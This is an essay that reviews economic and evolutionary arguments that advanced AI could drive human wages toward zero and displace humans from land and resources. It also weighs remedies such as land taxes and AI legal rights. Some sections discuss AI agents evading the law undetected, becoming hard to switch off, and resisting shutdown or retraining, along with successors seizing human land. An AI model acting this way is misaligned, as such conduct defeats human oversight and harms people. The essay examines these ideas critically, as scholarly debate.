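Machines have taken over human jobs for two centuries, yet wages have mostly risen. Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) showed how wages could rise this way and later collapse. In his model, each job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that does one job well raises the pay of the people who do the rest. But computers can also replace people, and they do so in more jobs as computing gets cheaper.

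As long as machines that can replace workers cost more than they would earn, nobody builds them, and wages rise with output per person. Once they become profitable, investors keep building them until they earn no more than any other computer. Human wages then fall with the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, as Hanson assumes in his example, a wage of $40,000 falls to $1,250 in ten years. Meanwhile, economic growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent.

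This result depends on investors being able to build as many machines as they like, at an ever lower price. Hanson also assumes that people's advantage over machines has an upper limit in every job. If that advantage stayed large enough in some jobs, wages could keep rising.

Korinek and Suh examine that second assumption more closely. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. Machines can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and the rest still require people. Because production needs every kind of task, people earn high wages as long as the tasks only they can do limit total production.

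Wages then depend on a race. Automation crowds people into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay, while investment in machines and buildings makes human work scarce again, which raises it. If automation gets too far ahead, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks need, and some have to compete directly with machines. Everyone's wage then falls to what a machine would cost, even though machines can't yet do everything. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

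| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, but never all of them | They keep rising, at about the pace of the past century in rich countries |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within five years | They collapse sooner |
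| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of harder ones left | They collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

Which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether there is a most difficult human task. Korinek and Suh suggest the brain's finite computing capacity as one reason to think there is. The successor argument assumes this in step 2. If we accept that step, only the two AGI scenarios are relevant, and wages collapse in both.

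### Would workers be poorer than before?

Restrepo also assumes that machines can do everything, but in his model workers' combined wages are higher than they were before AGI. A worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work with computing power. Workers' share of total income still falls towards zero, because computing power grows without limit and the number of workers doesn't.

In his proof, Restrepo imagines a small, representative group of workers who move to a zone without AGI, where they work exactly as people did before and produce just as much. If that were more than their wages outside, the move would increase total output. But he assumes that competitive markets already arrange work in the most productive way, so no such move can increase output, and wages outside must be at least as high as wages before AGI. Similarly, the chair maker earns only 4 cents an hour, but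 she can still make two chairs an hour and could trade them with other people who have no machines.

Restrepo acknowledges that this works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. The people in the zone would also need farmland, water, fuel and timber, and they would have to outbid the machine economy for them. He thinks AGI would help expand the supply of these resources, and that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, which would help people who own land.

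Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no automation, whereas people today live in a partly automated one. Full automation could therefore leave people better off than their distant ancestors but worse off than they are now.

Matthew Barnett puts the resources that Restrepo leaves out at the centre of the argument. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a standard equation for an economy's output:

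Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for anything that investment can't increase. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which is a × Y ÷ L. If machines can replace people perfectly, each new machine adds to L.

Suppose that labour's share of output (a) is 0.6, capital's (b) is 0.3 and land's (c) is 0.1. If machines multiply labour a thousandfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94 per cent. If capital also grows a thousandfold, wages fall by only half, because land is then the only input that hasn't grown. Technology would then have to double output from the same inputs to keep wages where they were. If land's share were 0.3, technology would have to raise output about eightfold.

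Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages up for many years, since AGI would speed up research too. He expects this to end eventually because progress must have physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to expect growth to end some day, but it is almost no help in predicting what will happen this century. Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are his own guesses, and quite different ones would also fit the equation.

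Barnett's argument also explains why wages could stay that low. Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, people died or had fewer surviving children, so labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If machines did most of the work, a fall in population would hardly make labour scarcer. The lowest possible wage would then be the cost of running a machine, which he expects to fall below the cost of feeding a person.

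People would not necessarily starve if their wages collapsed, because wages are not the only kind of income, and Barnett doesn't say that they would. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that most people would probably be much better off even then. They wrote this for the website of Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automating work.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to relying on Ricardo at all, because Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that both sides and their labour will continue to exist. A stronger party may get more from taking the weaker party's land than from trading for what the weaker party makes on it. His example is the European colonisation of the Americas. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but trade was not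 necessarily more profitable than taking their land.

Yudkowsky imagines successors that collect the Sun's light. They would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving the Earth its share, but he expects them to take that share too unless they care about something that lives here. His argument assumes that successors always want more and that nobody can make them respect human property. If somebody can, the successors would have to buy land from its human owners instead of taking it. The argument is a strong objection to the idea that trade alone protects the weaker side, but it concerns seizure more than market competition.

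### Work that people want from people

Customers sometimes care who does the work, though all these arguments for falling wages assume they don't. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where human struggle and achievement are part of what spectators pay for. Korinek and Suh call jobs that a society keeps for humans "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do every job.

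Demand for human work could support wages even if it were a small share of spending. In one version of Hanson's model, 5 per cent of income always goes to services that only people can provide, and wages then grow as fast as the economy. Workers in rich countries now receive roughly 60 per cent of national income. If the economy became 100 times larger and only 5 per cent of it went to human workers, together they would earn about eight times as much as they do today.

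Restrepo doubts that the preference for humans is so durable. He asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. He is probably right about medicine, since patients mainly want to get better. His reasoning is weaker for sport, because a faster machine is no substitute for a race between people.

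People still follow human chess champions, even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But few players earn a living from tournaments, because millions of people can watch the same game. A preference for human workers could support far more jobs in personal services such as hairdressing and childcare, because each worker can serve only a few customers at a time.

Demand for human work also has to come from someone who can pay. If humans kept a large share of the world's income, they could spend it on one another's work. If nearly all of it went to successors, human earnings would depend on whether the successors would pay for things because humans did them, such as running races.

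### The horse analogy

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with farm horses, whose role tractors had reduced and then eliminated. The comparison appeals to people who expect wages to collapse, because horses lost their role without becoming any worse at pulling things, and even though they had a comparative advantage in some kind of work throughout.

According to the US Department of Agriculture, the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at nearly 27 million around 1918, then fell to about 14 million in 1940, under 8 million in 1950 and about 3 million in 1960. That is a decline of almost 90 per cent in 42 years, or about 5 per cent a year.

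For most of the nineteenth century, machines increased the demand for horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee noted in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways were spreading. Horses carried freight to and from the stations that the railways served. Engines small enough to put in a cart later replaced them. Hanson's model has the same pattern, with machines raising the demand for workers before replacing them, so two centuries of rising human wages are weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

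A horse has to earn more than it costs to keep. Smith argues that the main problem was the city land stables occupied and the time people spent looking after horses, because both were worth more in other uses once motor vehicles arrived. Feed mattered less, since it became cheaper. Barnett makes a similar argument about land. People also need space and food, and a market would not supply these merely because human work was still worth something.

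But the horse analogy explains how wages could collapse much better than it explains how humans could die out. Horses owned nothing, so once their work lost its value they had no other claim on feed or shelter. People own homes, savings and businesses, and they can vote for taxes and pensions, though these protections might fail.

Owners also decided how many horses there would be. They stopped breeding replacements and sent many old animals to slaughter. People have no owners and decide for themselves how many children to have. Lower wages might lead them to have fewer, but poor families have often had more children than rich ones, so low wages would not necessarily reduce the population.

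A horse can learn only a few jobs, whereas displaced farm workers retrained and moved into factories and offices. This difference matters less than it seems. Retraining helps when machines can do some jobs and not others, but if machines did every job better, including new ones, a retrained worker would still have to work for no more than the machine would cost.

The number of horses in America later recovered, reaching about 7 million in 2017, as estimated by the American Horse Council, an industry group. Most were kept for riding, racing and company. They are expensive to keep and do little that a machine could not do better. People keep them because they like horses, and the horses have no control over how long that lasts. Customers might similarly pay for human services after machines had become cheaper.

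### Employment so far

Current AI can't do every job better than people, so today's employment figures show only the early effects of automation and can't test these models of full automation.

Before the current wave of AI, automation in the United States reduced workers' share of income without making the typical worker poorer. According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share of national income fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Average pay still rises after such a fall if output per worker grows by more than 16 per cent, and it grew by several times that much. The paper estimates that more automation would raise average wages further, though it might increase inequality and lower pay in some industries.

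AI may already be making it harder for young people to find work in the most affected occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had stayed stable or grown. In their August 2026 update, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the gap.

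Scenarios for the next few years are much milder than the models of full automation. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes the economy 32 per cent larger by 2030. In that case, wages in jobs that consist mainly of thinking are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs grow faster than they otherwise would. Anthropic, which develops AI, offers this as a scenario, so it is not evidence that it will happen.

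Average pay could be a misleading guide to how workers will fare. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that as an economy approaches full automation, workers' total earnings can shrink while average pay in the remaining human jobs stays the same or rises. Suppose 100 people earn $50,000 each, and ten years later only 20 of them have jobs, at $80,000 each. Average pay among those with jobs has risen by 60 per cent, but the group's total earnings have fallen from $5 million to $1.6 million.

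Edhan and Hellman also describe a possible limit on automation. Workers' savings pay for some of the investment in new machines, so if automation cuts wages too quickly, that investment can run short. The limit no longer applies once the owners of machines can pay for further automation out of their own income.

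## Could people who earn nothing from work survive?

People who lost all their earnings would not necessarily go hungry. About a third of the world's population is under 15 or over 65, and most of them live on something other than their own wages. Step 3 of the successor argument therefore holds only if these other sources of support would fail too.

### Living without wages

Young children live on what their parents give them out of affection and legal duty. Parents can pass on only what they have, so their children are no more secure than they are. Pensioners live largely on transfers, such as Social Security in the United States. Taxes on current workers' wages pay for most of Social Security, so if wages collapsed, pensioners would have to use their votes to secure other funding. Landowners can live on rent even if nobody would hire them, as long as courts and police enforce their ownership.

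Citizens of oil-rich places often receive part of the oil revenue. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to it. The payment would have been harder to cut if residents had owned shares in the fund outright.

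None of these people has to be useful to an employer, but they all depend on others to honour their claims. Even if others do, the claims may buy less and less of what people need.

### Getting richer and buying less land

Suppose humans and machine-run firms start with equal wealth, and courts protect everyone's property. Human wealth grows by 7 per cent a year after people pay for what they consume, while the firms' wealth grows by 10 per cent. The amount of land is fixed, and its price rises at the same rate as the firms' wealth. Each side's starting wealth is 1 in the table.

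| Year | Human wealth | Firms' wealth | Human share of the total | Land humans could buy, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 25 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 33% | 50% |
| 50 | 29 | 117 | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 868 | 13,781 | 6% | 6% |

After a century, humans could buy about 870 times as much of anything whose price had stayed the same. But they hold only about 6 per cent of the total wealth and could buy about 94 per cent less land than at the start, even though nobody has robbed them or broken a contract.

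Humans lose ground here only because their wealth grows more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that AI will give everyone equally good investment advice, so all existing fortunes will grow at the same rate. Humans would then keep their half. But if both sides earned 10 per cent a year and humans spent 3 per cent of their wealth each year, the result would match the table.

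People getting that much richer don't have to keep spending the same fraction. If they held their spending at its first-year level, they would still have about 41 per cent of the total after a century. That would take extraordinary restraint, and higher land prices would make it harder by raising the cost of food and housing.

The average also doesn't show how many people start with nothing. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. They expect the rich to pull further ahead under full automation because they save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Humans own today's firms, so unless AI systems came to own property themselves, some humans would also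 own the machine-run firms in the example, and the remaining humans would lose out to those owners.

### The race for land and energy

The last column of the table shows the mechanism behind Moravec's prediction that robot industries would price humans out of matter, energy and space. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz give a fuller account in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017). They describe a "Malthusian race", after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth tends to outrun the food supply. In this race, humans and AI systems both use resources to reproduce. The resources needed to raise a child have changed little, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

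Suppose a hectare of land can support either five people or five machines, and the machines become twice as efficient every two years. After 20 years, machines on that hectare can do the work of about 5,000 of the original ones, but the hectare can still support only five people. Unless the same work has become 1,000 times less valuable, the machines' owner can offer much more for the land than before.

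Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to gain at first, because the machines make goods cheap and mostly use resources that people don't need, such as silicon. They then expect the machines to multiply until land and energy become too expensive for ordinary humans. They assume that humans do not or cannot own the AI systems, since otherwise the machines' income would go to humans.

Solar power already has a mild version of this effect on farmland. American farmers told Purdue University in 2024 that solar developers often offered $1,000 or more a year to lease an acre, while the US Department of Agriculture put the average rent for cropland at about $160. A farmer who owns the field can take the offer and be better off, but a tenant farmer who can't match it loses the field.

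People can also starve because others outbid them. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, in which 2 to 3 million people died. He calculated that the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, and the wages of rural labourers had not kept up. Peasants who grew rice and sharecroppers who received part of the crop did better than labourers who lived on cash wages. Other scholars dispute Sen's harvest figures and think the shortage was worse, but a shortage alone would not explain why the labourers suffered so much more.

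Korinek and Stiglitz point out that humans start out owning scarce resources, and that people who live on their own land don't have to pay its rising price. But they may sell it, because they are less patient than AI systems or because AI systems can earn more from the land and so offer more. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding such sales, which would create what they call a human "reservation". Unlike land, energy gets used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rises with its price.

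This squeeze could take a long time to arrive. Trammell and Patel estimate that only about 5 per cent of world income goes to owners of natural resources. They point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. At the rates in the ownership example, a family with that much wealth could still buy about 25 acres after a century. But they expect the resource share to approach 100 per cent eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

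### Taxing land and capital

If scarce land made food unaffordable, it would also make landowners rich, and a government could tax their land. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that this does no economic damage, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. If land earned five per cent of world income, that would be about $670 a year for each person today. If the economy grew tenfold and land's share stayed the same, a tax that captured all of it could pay everyone about $6,700 a year. The tax would also raise more as land took a larger share of income, which is when people would need the money most.

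Trammell and Patel think that taxing natural resources would not contain inequality, since the tax could raise no more than the small share of income those resources earn. They recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Redistribution should be politically easier once nobody has to be rewarded for working hard. They also consider limiting how fast people may spend their assets, since people who spent everything could never earn it back.

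However, capital can move abroad, and rapid growth would make it move faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. The second country then holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent, or after a year if it is 100 per cent. They conclude that a tax high enough to contain inequality would need international agreement, which would be hard to get because a country that refused to join could soon outgrow the rest.

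The economist Brian Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that labour's share of income would fall to zero only if machines could perfectly replace people in every job, or if investors could keep adding machines indefinitely without returns falling too low. He thinks the second is unlikely, partly because new models quickly make old machines obsolete and investors have to earn back that loss. Until one of these conditions is met, a tax on capital would leave people with fewer machines to work with and so lower their wages.

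Given the assumption in step 2 that machines can do every job better, Albrecht's objection matters mainly for when to tax capital heavily. A government that did so too soon would harm the workers it wanted to help. But if it waited until human work was worthless, people might no longer have the power to make it act.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people would lose this power. They think governments and markets serve people fairly well because they rely on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Voting and consumer choice also constrain institutions, but both could weaken once institutions no longer needed human labour. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. The companies could use their wealth to influence policy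 and public opinion, and so become even wealthier.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans prosper but lose their share of the economy and control over its direction. In the worse one, they can't meet their basic needs. AI systems may outbid them for land and energy, and businesses may stop making things that only humans use. Even people with some money could go without, because a fertiliser plant or a vaccine factory has large fixed costs and may close if its customers can't cover them.

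In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. Rulers who can live on oil money need a productive population less, and many have neglected theirs. AI would give governments and companies income that depends on even fewer people and, unlike oil, would not run out.

Oil money has benefited citizens much more in some countries than in others. *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a person in the two decades to 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers are more generous when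 they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 for each citizen.

The oil curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. In many of the countries that now look cursed, poor government may have come before the reliance on oil and minerals.

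AI could leave citizens in a worse position than those of any oil state, because machines could replace soldiers and police as well as workers. A ruler with a loyal robot army would have little to fear from a revolt. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from the ability to do damage as well as from being needed, and that people could deliberately keep enough of that ability to have a say in how resources are shared. Relying on it would be dangerous, especially if it meant weapons that a few angry people could use.

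A stronger reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that democracies already support people who will never work, including those with severe disabilities. But workers pay for this support and may want it for themselves or their families one day. No country has had to support nearly everyone this way, so we can't tell how much of today's generosity depends on most people being useful.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give voters time to secure claims that don't depend on their work, while they still had bargaining power.

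### Would successors respect human property?

In a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need their new neighbours to respect property, but not to want their skills or share their values. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves, people could live well on their "retirement income".

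Successors would have some reason to keep such a law, because they would also differ in strength from one another. Any that might one day be weak could fear a rule that let the strong take what they wanted. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings and secure property could keep many people's descendants alive, although richer rivals might outbid them for scarce things such as houses with a sea view. The ownership example shows that farmland could become scarce too.

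Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that humans could enforce their rights against far more intelligent beings, and compare humans in that position to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Yet a two-year-old can inherit a house and keep it, because other adults will stop anyone who tries to take it. Humans could be secure in the same way if enough successors wanted to uphold the law. But the successors could also agree that the law protected only themselves, and the difference between humans and machines would make that rule easy to apply.

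In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to protect humans. They argue that current law encourages conflict. Companies own their AI systems and will want to shut down or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals, which gives a capable system a reason to resist.

Suppose that living in peace is worth 3 to each side, and that a surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is the one Salib and Goldstein describe.)

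One proposal would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts could then enforce billions of small deals, such as computing power in exchange for a new medicine, though they could not enforce a promise not to destroy humanity. If this trade added 2 to each side's payoff from peace, bringing it to 5, peace would be worth more than attacking a peaceful partner, which would be worth 4. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade would make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

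The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. If human work were nearly worthless, trade might be worth only 0.1 to the successors, and they would again gain by attacking. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, because people may keep a comparative advantage. But the person who earned 4 cents an hour making chairs also had a comparative advantage, and a successor would lose very little by going without her chairs. People could offer land instead, though a successor strong enough to win a war could take it.

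Property rights for AI systems would also allow machine-run firms to grow richer than humans and outbid them for land, as in the ownership example. So even if these rights made violence less likely, they could make it easier for humans to lose their share of resources peacefully, unless governments combined them with taxes or limits on land sales.

### How Māori lost their land

In nineteenth-century New Zealand, Māori lost most of their land to a more powerful society through sales, force and law, while disease greatly reduced their numbers. They owned nearly the whole country in 1840, when many of their chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Under the English text, they could keep their land as long as they wished, but the Crown had the first right to buy it. The number of settlers grew from about 2,000 in 1840 to about 700,000 by 1896, by which time they controlled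 the government.

The price mechanism worked in the opposite way from Moravec's. Māori could lawfully sell land only to the Crown, so the Crown could pay very little. In 1848 it bought more than 13 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for £2,000 and left them reserves of about ten acres per person. Settlers in Canterbury were soon paying up to £3 an acre.

The government also used force. It invaded the Waikato region in July 1863, a month after The Press printed Butler's letter about machines. Over the next few years it confiscated about 3 million acres there and elsewhere, some of which it later returned or paid for.

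In the North Island, Māori lost more land through law than through confiscation. From 1865 the Native Land Court converted communal land into titles for named individuals, who could sell it. Owners had to pay for surveys, court fees and lodging during long hearings, and many sold land to clear the debts. Māori held about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 27 per cent in 1910.

Hanson's condition failed here because the settlers had secure property among themselves but put Māori land under a separate court, overseen by a parliament they dominated. A later New Zealand law resembles Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy. Since 1993, it has made the remaining Māori land hard to sell outside the owners' kin groups, and sales have become rare.

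The Māori population fell from perhaps 80,000 in 1840 to about 42,000 in 1896. Most of the deaths came from introduced diseases, which poverty and crowding after the loss of land made deadlier. The population then recovered, even though Māori were still losing land. Nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori in the 2023 census.

### From poverty to extinction

A population dies out only if deaths exceed births until nobody is left, and poverty alone has not usually caused that. Women in Niger, one of the world's poorest countries, have about six children each. Despite decades of neglect, Equatorial Guinea's population has roughly quadrupled since 1990, partly because of immigration. Even Bengal had more people in 1951 than before the 1943 famine.

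Korinek and Stiglitz think people wouldn't have to starve, but suggest they might have too few children because they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for them. House prices already have some effect of this kind. In *House Prices and Birth Rates* (2014), Lisa Dettling and Melissa Kearney estimated that when American house prices rose by $10,000, births fell by 2.4 per cent among people who did not own a home. Among owners, who had become richer, births rose by 5 per cent.

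Low birth rates would take a long time to cause extinction. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. If women everywhere had 1.5 on average, it would take 68 generations, or about 2,000 years, for 8.2 billion people to dwindle to one. At South Korea's recent rate of about 0.75, it would take more than 600 years.

The average would probably not stay that low, because some groups choose to have large families. Suppose a group of 1 million people doubles every generation while everyone else averages 1.5 children. After ten generations, the group has about 1 billion members and the rest of humanity has shrunk to about 280 million. This assumes the children keep their parents' habits and can feed themselves. The Amish, a religious community in North America, have grown at roughly this rate, but many took up trades such as carpentry as farmland became expensive. Those trades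 might no longer earn them a living if machines did every job better.

Extinction would therefore require even people determined to have children to run out of resources. If humans kept a fixed area of land and shared it, each person's share would grow as the population fell, and the population could stabilize at a lower level. At today's yields, 6 per cent of today's farmland would feed about 6 per cent of today's population, or nearly 500 million people, about as many as were alive in 1500.

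The human holding would have to shrink much further than that. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, or about 0.2 hectares a person, so 10,000 people would need about 2,000 hectares. In the ownership example, the amount of land humans can buy halves every 25 years. If they could afford all the world's cropland at the start, they could afford only 2,000 hectares after about 490 years. But growth of 10 per cent a year for 490 years would multiply the firms' wealth by about 2 × 10²⁰, and growth would probably reach physical limits long before then. Once growth stopped, humans would lose more land only if they sold it to pay for what they consumed, or if someone took it.

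## Does competition among AI systems select for indifference to humans?

Step 5 of the successor argument is that nothing stops displacement. Successors that cared about people could leave them enough land to live on, however little human work was worth. But Dan Hendrycks, director of the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would tend to eliminate AI systems like that. He argues that uncaring systems would have an advantage, so they could spread even if most developers wanted caring ones.

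### Why uncaring systems might spread

The argument's premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

To support the first premise, Hendrycks applies Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems vary, because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. Later systems resemble earlier ones, because developers modify old versions, reuse training data or imitate a successful rival. Resemblance is enough to meet this condition, even if no system copies itself exactly. Finally, some systems spread further than others, which is what he means by fitness.

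Competition between firms and between states affects which AI systems spread. Suppose one company tells its AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, never to break the law. A less careful rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law. The second agent has all the first one's options plus some illegal ones, so it does better whenever it can gain from breaking the law undetected. The rival grows, and other companies copy its agent.

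Competition also encourages people to stop checking AI agents' work. Staff review an agent's work carefully at first, but after a year without a correction the reviews look like a waste of money. The company gives the agent vaguer goals, then access to bank accounts, then the power to hire and fire. Some systems will also be harder to switch off than others. An agent that handles payroll, deliveries and customer accounts is more likely to be running in ten years than one that no other operations depend on.

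Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Systems that learn from data have since replaced such programs because they perform better, although engineers understand them less well. This shift is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but weaker evidence of growing indifference to people, since a modern chatbot is much harder to inspect than Deep Blue but also much better at working out what someone wants.

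### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that helps to spread a system's own information, such as its code or habits, often at the expense of others. The behaviour need not be intentional. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host.

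By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job can behave selfishly without any idea of what a human is. A chatbot can too, if it is so charming that users protest when a company wants to retire it. An AI system that helps other AI systems but not humans also counts as selfish, because similar systems carry similar information.

Defining selfishness broadly makes it easier to conclude that AI systems will be selfish, but it also makes that conclusion less alarming. Spreadsheet programs would fit the broad definition because they spread partly by replacing bookkeepers, yet few people would call them a threat to humanity. The successor argument requires AI systems to disregard people's needs whenever doing so helps the systems spread. Showing that AI systems will be selfish in the broad sense does not show that they will do this.

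Animals do help one another, and biologists can explain much of this help through kinship. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping relatives spreads if:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two. Between a human and an AI system r is practically zero, so no realistic benefit would be large enough for selection to favour helping. Hendrycks points out that humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that few people would want AI systems to treat them the way people treat cows. Copies of the same AI system could be nearly identical, so kinship might lead them to favour one another.

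Animals also help those who can return the favour. This could protect people for as long as they had something to offer, but the chair maker who earned 4 cents an hour had very little. Hendrycks gives the example of ravens, which people rarely cooperate with because the two have little to exchange. A jury of several adults may judge better than one expert, but adding toddlers would not improve it. Hendrycks similarly expects groups made up entirely of AI systems to eventually outperform groups that include people.

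More intelligent systems might instead conclude on their own that they should treat people well. This would protect people only if reason could discover moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the systems acted on them. Hendrycks considers it foolish to rely on all three conditions being met. For example, a system that wanted to maximize pleasure might conclude that machines could feel more of it than humans on the same amount of energy.

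These are good reasons to think that blind selection would not make AI systems kind to people. But kinship and reciprocity matter less when someone else decides which animals reproduce. A sheepdog works for a farmer who is not its kin, and would do so even if it had no concept of a fair exchange, because generations of farmers bred the dogs that worked well.

### Is capability the same as fitness?

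Hendrycks also notes that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. An AI system that could think a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider its reply for every second that passed. It could read every book on a subject and keep up relationships with millions of other systems. It could also copy itself instantly, while people need nine months to have a child and about 20 years to raise one. He concludes that AI systems will be far more capable and far fitter than humans.

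Most of this comparison is about capability, but Hendrycks defines fitness as how far something spreads. Deep Blue was better at chess than any human, yet IBM retired it after the match. In Hendrycks's account of web browsers, Internet Explorer was slow and insecure, but for years Microsoft gave it an advantage by requiring it for some websites and preventing users from removing it. Its fitness was high in the environment Microsoft had arranged and fell as the web changed.

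The speed of copying is closer to fitness, but it only sets an upper limit on how many copies can run. A company could copy a model's file thousands of times a day, but the copies would do nothing until someone supplied chips and electricity. The number that run depends on how much their owners expect to earn from them.

Hendrycks treats automation as an indicator that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, but biologists measure human fitness in surviving children. A cashier who loses her job to a machine may go on to have fewer children if she can't afford a larger home, or more if she has more time. Hendrycks thinks AI systems could reduce human fitness to zero, but to do so they would have to deprive people of land, food or energy. Faster thinking might help them do that, but it is a separate step in the argument.

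### Cowen's request for a model

Hendrycks argues almost entirely in words, although evolutionary biologists and economists have many mathematical models he could have used. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen said that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked what model could justify so high a figure.

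Cowen wanted any such model to include people's tendency to spread the AI systems that please them, at least early on, as when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since most don't look for ruthlessness when hiring. He also wanted the model to allow for people giving AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. Systems that did no work would lose their funding, which is also a form of selection.

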